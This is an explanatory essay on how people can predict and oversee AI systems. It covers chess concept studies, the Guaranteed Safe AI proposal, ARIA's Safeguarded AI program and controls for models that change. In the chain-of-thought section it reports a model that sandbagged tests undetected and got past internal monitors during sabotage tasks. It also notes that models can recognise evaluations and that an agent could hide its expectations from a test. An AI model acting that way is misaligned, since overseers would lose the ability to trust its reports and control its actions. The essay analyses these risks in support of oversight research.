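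One puzzle shows how subtle these ideas can be. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, provoking a small pawn move, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the defenses around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up its queen and still stand better, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept.

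The grandmasters seem to have learned something useful that nobody could put into words. This is encouraging for chess players but less so for anyone who wants to predict an AI system. Solving a puzzle meant predicting AlphaZero's move, and after the lesson some of the best players in the world still failed about half the time. They would do better in ordinary positions, because the puzzles were hard by design. But the study covered only concepts that another program could learn, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

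### Reading a language model's written reasoning

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This text, called a *chain of thought*, may be an incomplete translation of the model's expectations into human terms. A model trained on human writing may also write what a person would say instead of what it expects, much as the human simulator does. When researchers changed the line length Claude reported, its line breaks didn't move, which is a small example of the gap between what a model uses and what it can put into words.

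In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

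OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

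A system's model of the world can also include the fact that it is being tested. Researchers have found that language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use at rates better than chance. Good behavior during a test is weaker evidence of how such a system will behave in ordinary use, because the system may detect differences between the two that the tester misses.

### Predictions that don't require access to the model

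An observer who can't read a system's model can still predict some outcomes from the system's skill and goal. The grandmasters didn't need AlphaZero's concepts to know that it would beat them. The rules of chess define winning, so this prediction holds however AlphaZero represents the board. It leaves open which moves AlphaZero will play. In the vault, an observer can similarly predict that the camera will show a diamond, but not that the diamond will be there, because the system chooses plans by how the video looks.

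Sometimes an observer can predict individual choices too, by knowing the environment rather than the system. A robot that is competent at the betting goals used by Richens and colleagues will choose the bet that is clearly more likely to win, and the observer can identify that bet by studying the door, whatever categories the robot uses. This fails when the system has learned something the observer hasn't, which is often the reason for using the system.

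Physical limits are more dependable. A robot that is too weak to force open a locked door can't do so, whatever its model contains. A record of past behavior also helps, as long as new situations resemble the old ones in the ways that matter to the system. Without access to the model, an observer has to guess which ways those are. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes did very well on ordinary trips, but a passenger couldn't have learned from that record that they handled detours poorly.

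A system's mistakes are the hardest part of its behavior to predict, because they depend on where its model differs from the world. In Aguilar Martín's cart simulation, the planner whose model lacked a wall drove into it on every run. Someone who knew only the planner's goal and how well it searched would have expected it to do well, but anyone who could read its model and knew about the wall could have predicted the crash.

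## Oversight with human-supplied and with AI-built models

Someone who could read the planner's model in Aguilar Martín's cart simulation could have prevented the crash by adding the missing wall. Several prominent AI researchers therefore want people to keep control of the models that powerful systems plan with. Some also want a mathematical proof that, if such a model is accurate, a system will not cause harm. Critics reply that nobody can write an adequate model of the open world, and that a proof based on an inadequate one gives false assurance.

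### Why people might want to keep the model

When people write a model, they use their own concepts. If a rule forbids a robot from shutting a door on someone, an engineer can find the door and the person in the model and check what the rule covers. If the model is in the system's own terms, someone first has to work out which parts of it the rule refers to, a problem known as ontology mismatch.

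Having humans write the model also keeps the check separate from the system it checks. If one AI system writes both a plan and the model for judging it, a mistake or a deliberate omission in the model could hide the danger in the plan. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this reason for not fully automating world modeling. Ammann, who directs a British research program in this area, also sees a use for formal models in negotiations. Two parties that don't trust each other can inspect the same model and check the same proof, whereas trusting one party's test results usually requires access to information that it wants to keep secret.

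### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Josh Tenenbaum, set out the best-known plan of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its precautions within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

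The plan has three parts, which the robot at the sticking door can illustrate.

- The *world model* is the engineer's table, plus the fact that a push takes ten seconds.
- The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose the robot must reach the next room within a minute on at least 99.9 percent of trips.
- The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

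If the robot plans to keep pushing, it has time for six pushes, and the verifier calculates

$$1-0.2^6=0.99994$$

so the plan passes. For a realistic system, the verifier would need a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. An AI system could search for the proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check one. The system that proposes the plan may itself be unreadable, because the verifier doesn't depend on understanding how it arrived at the plan.

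Dalrymple and colleagues grade ways of producing the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the door.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | the reward-trained policy |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | the predictive network |
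| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to specific human-made ones | a network that proposes theories of the door and takes the engineer's table seriously |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | the agent's program after experts have checked every line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | a model of the lock and hinge derived from mechanics |
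| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | a proof that the robot's software never issues two push commands in one second |

The list includes programs written by language models, such as WorldCoder's, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They put manually written models at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since the engineer's handwritten table would qualify even though she didn't derive it from physics. They acknowledge that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, the economy or ecosystems by hand. A system could then use a stronger model for its own machinery and a weaker one for its dealings with people.

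Specifications range from none at all to a complete statement of everything people might want in any context. Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. The weakest part limits the safety of the whole system, so a flawless proof adds little if the specification omits the harm that occurs.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that develops theories to explain its observations and answers questions about what would happen, but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Someone could ask it how likely another system's plan is to cause harm, and block the plan if the probability is too high.

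Dalrymple and colleagues describe the 2024 version as using a neural network to estimate $P(T\mid D)$, the probability of each theory $T$ given the data $D$. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.9 to the theory that a push opens the door 80 percent of the time, and 0.1 to the theory that someone has changed the lock and a push now works only 30 percent of the time. Three pushes then fail in a row. The weights become 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072 and 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343, so the probability of a changed lock rises to 0.83. The system's estimate that the next push will work falls to about 0.39. A model that stored only the figure 0.8 could not represent uncertainty about that figure in this way.

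The network usually can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it approximates them, and more training should make the approximation more accurate. Training could also favor theories that the system can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. But the system can become more confident that the lock was changed only if that theory is among those it considers.

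Prediction may also be hard to keep separate from agency. A user could make a predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author of the 2024 paper responds to the criticism that such tools are unstable and uncompetitive. He argues that a system without goals of its own can solve any problem people want solved, by returning solutions with proofs. He accepts that someone might turn a tool into an agent, so he wants verified gatekeepers around important infrastructure.

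### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a program that David Dalrymple launched to develop this approach. The program's original plan, from early 2024, was to use frontier AI in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers.

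In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the program. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could finish.

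Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The program ends in late 2027.

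Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal proof has already succeeded there. In an earlier program by the US defense research agency DARPA, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A model of software can also be unusually close to the thing it describes, since a program's text largely determines what the program does. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy. Ammann wants to extend the tools to physical systems and scientific models as the tools mature, but that part of the original idea remains mostly untested.

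### A proof holds only for its model

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The station's radar had detected a reflection from the rising moon that its designers hadn't predicted.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof that the warning system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers first form a model of a problem and then write a program in its terms. A proof can show that the program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world, a question for which Smith thought there was no theory at all. A model has to leave things out to be useful, but a machine acts in a world where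 those things still exist. Smith's example is traffic lights that use metal detectors to sense waiting vehicles and fail to respond to bicycles.

The same can happen to the proof about the robot. Suppose someone changes the lock and the true chance that a push opens the door falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The calculation that gave 99.99 percent is still valid for the old table, but six pushes now open the real door with probability $1-0.7^6$, or 88 percent. The robot misses its deadline on about one trip in nine, instead of the one in 15,625 calculated in the proof.

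Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, restates Smith's point when she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) draws a more favorable conclusion from the same fact. It argues that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can examine them, which is harder with an informal judgment that a system seems safe.

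### What the defenders reply

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most practical is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

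If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the formula gives 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Someone must also know $\varepsilon$, which measures how well the model fits the world, so choosing its value raises Smith's question again.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. The theorems about agents with many goals partly support this. But the theorems show that the agent has the information, not that people could write it down or read it, so the reply is stronger for AI-built models than for human-supplied ones.

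Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to someone who prefers testing, but it gives no reason to expect the explicit assumptions to be accurate enough.

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that guarantees will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points out that the proof for NASA's Perseverance lander covered only its onboard software, not the physical landing on Mars. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Specialists call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that can happen and possibly more.

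This works for the door, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the engineer replaces 0.8 with "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9". The new table is still true after the lock changes, but it guarantees only an 88 percent chance of success within a minute. To guarantee 99.9 percent, the robot would need 20 pushes, or 200 seconds. If the engineer also allows for a locked door that never opens, no number of pushes is enough.

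People disagree mainly about whether models of important systems can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove anything useful. One commenter, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper originated and was offered co-authorship, calls the expectation that they can "risible" and the approach "vaporware". A defender replied that the criticism came less than a year after the paper and that funded projects would test the approach. ARIA later decided against new physical-systems projects, so there will be fewer of those tests.

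People are especially hard to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a range of possible human behavior and requiring the plan to be safe for all of it. Another commenter asks how anyone could do that for a system that can manipulate people. Ammann accepts much of this limitation and thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

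For DNA synthesis, how much biology must be modeled depends on the safety check chosen. Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a synthesis machine safe, because a new virus's effects depend on the entire human body. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, though this would also exclude some useful gene therapies. The co-author in the discussion proposes an even simpler check, comparing each sequence with a list that a biosafety board has approved. A machine can do that without a model of biology, but the board still has to decide which sequences to approve.

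### When AI writes the model and people audit it

A middle course is to have AI write the model and people check it before a system uses it. Ammann's program relies on this arrangement. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which are also what they most need to audit. Ammann wants tools that help auditors find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but the revised plan reports no results on how many errors auditors catch.

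In related work, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that AI translations of ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A verifier may then prove a different claim from the one intended. An auditor who checks only that the program runs and passes its proofs would miss this error.

Missing rules are harder to spot than wrong ones. No line in the incomplete chess program was obviously false. The agent's five-line program for the door has the same weakness. An auditor can see that it distinguishes two places to push and can ask how many pushes each figure is based on. But the program includes nothing about a lock, so the auditor has to think of that possibility without help from the program.

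When instructions are as long as Qwen-AgentWorld's, reviewers may approve them without understanding how all the rules interact. Another AI system could suggest situations for the auditor to consider, such as a changed lock or a door that someone is holding shut. It would help most if it were trained differently from the system that wrote the model, since similar systems may overlook the same things.

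*Accountable partial understanding* recommends allowing AI to help produce formal evidence as long as others can inspect it independently. A proof checker can check a claim about the program's logic, but someone has to test the door itself to check that pushing it works 80 percent of the time.

### Checking an agent's plans against its own model

Another middle course starts with an agent that already works well. Richens and colleagues propose that, for safety, an observer use their recovery theorem to obtain the agent's transition table and check the agent's plans against it.

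The observer could also use the either-or questions to find out whether the agent has noticed the new lock. With five tries, an agent that still relies on the old figure of 0.8 switches to betting on "at most $k$ openings" at $k=4$. An agent that has learned the true figure of 0.3 switches at $k=1$, because the chance of at most one opening in five tries is now 53 percent. An engineer who sees the agent switch at $k=1$ can infer that something about the door has changed, even if the agent has no way to report it.

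This check lets the engineer reject plans that the agent expects to cause harm, such as one that the recovered table predicts will break the door. It can't catch harm that the agent doesn't expect, because the table reproduces the agent's mistake. An agent that still relies on 0.8 will propose pushing, and its own model will also predict that pushing is quickest. Finding that error takes a second model or new measurements.

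The check is also least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. The recovered table can leave out rare events, and it uses the observer's categories. An agent that recognized the questions as a test could choose its answers to hide what it expects. The theorem's guarantee wouldn't apply to that agent, because it would be failing at the goals it was given.

### What happens when the lock changes

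The four ways of supplying a model lead to different problems when the chance of opening the door falls to 0.3. Suppose the detour takes 20 seconds. With the old lock, pushing took 12.5 seconds on average, so every robot pushed. With the new lock, pushing takes 33.3 seconds on average, so a robot that keeps pushing wastes about 13 seconds per trip.

| Source of the model | Who notices | Who can inspect the error | Who can correct it | Can the system change it without approval? |
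|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's table | the engineer, if someone logs the pushes | anyone who can read the table | the engineer, by editing one cell | no, unless it has permission to edit the table |
| Separate learned model | software that compares predictions with results | specialists can query the prediction but not easily explain it | the makers, by retraining on new recordings | only if it keeps learning during use |
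| Implicit model in a policy | people who see that the robot is late | specialists, indirectly, from its choices or internal activity | the makers, through more practice | yes, if it keeps learning or adapts from memory |
| AI-written program | the agent, when it compares the program with its record | anyone who can read the code | the agent or a programmer | yes, unless its permissions prevent it |

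The engineer's table gives people the most control, but it can stay wrong for months if nobody compares it with the door. Errors in the predictive network are easier to detect because software can check the figures it keeps producing. However, retraining the network is less precise than editing a cell in the table, and new recordings of this door could change its predictions for other doors.

The reward-trained policy is the hardest to oversee. It makes no explicit prediction that could turn out wrong, so the only sign of a problem may be that the robot arrives late. It might also have learned during training to give up on a door after several failures. Its behavior would then change while its weights stayed the same, so the change would not fall under a rule that people must approve every new version of the network.

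An agent that maintains its own program may adapt fastest, but it has to interpret random results. One failed push is unremarkable when pushes fail a fifth of the time. After a run of failures, the agent might correctly lower its estimate of how often pushes succeed, or it might notice that the lock changed on a rainy day and write a rule that the door opens only in dry weather. Anyone who reads the new rule can question it, but if the agent has already started to plan with it, that will be too late to correct the first few trips.

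### Controls for a model that can change

The simplest control these differences suggest is to keep every version of a model, with a record of who or what changed it, when, and on what evidence. Each proof should name the version it depends on. When the value changes from 0.8 to 0.3, the proof that the robot will meet its deadline no longer applies, and the verifier has to run again. The tools Ammann plans would automate part of this by keeping each model's history and rejecting changes that lack a required proof.

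A system that can edit its model also needs limits on which edits take effect. Having a person approve every new estimate would be impractical, but the engineer could let the system move the figure between 0.7 and 0.9 on its own and require approval for anything outside that range. New variables and rules, such as the one about rain, deserve closer review because they change what the model is about.

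Whether a change makes a system more cautious depends on the task, so it isn't always safe to accept a change because it seems cautious. A lower estimate of the chance that a door will open is cautious for a robot that has to get through the door, but risky for a robot that must never let a fire door swing open.

Whoever tests the model should use observations that its author neither selected nor saw. If an AI agent wrote the model as a program, the agent should not be able to edit the test record. The tests should include situations that the planner will seek out, because a small random sample can easily miss a rare rule, as Aguilar Martín's harm formula shows. For the door, 20 new pushes are enough to detect the new lock. Suppose the engineer rejects the old figure of 0.8 when 11 or fewer pushes succeed. If 0.8 is still correct, she will wrongly reject it about 1 percent of the time. She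 will detect a fall to 0.3 more than 99 percent of the time, but a fall to 0.7 only about 11 percent of the time.

The same comparison can run while the robot works, and the robot can switch to a safer procedure when predictions fail. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls such monitoring the most mature of the methods it reviews and the only one with demonstrated commercial use, though monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps. The safety guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it still is. One commenter on Ammann's post objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is fairer as a criticism of the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", which suggests more than a conditional proof can provide.

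Monitoring detects an error only after some predictions have failed, which is too late if one failure could be a disaster. Ammann describes a design that doesn't wait for failures, in which the main controller may act only if a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety afterward. With a 60-second limit and a 20-second detour, the robot may push four times, because it can still take the detour after the fourth push. It then meets the deadline whether the chance of opening is 0.8, 0.3 or zero. The wrong model still wastes time, because with the new lock the robot takes the detour on 24 percent of trips instead of 0.16 percent.

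This guarantee still assumes that the detour is open and takes 20 seconds, but those facts are easier to check than the behavior of a lock. The backup also has to finish the job safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

A backup that relies on people needs enough time and a working connection to them. The staff who doubted the 1960 missile warning had time to consider where Khrushchev was, but Smith was writing about proposed systems that would make launch decisions in seconds. Even in 1960, the first attempt to override the moonrise error failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.
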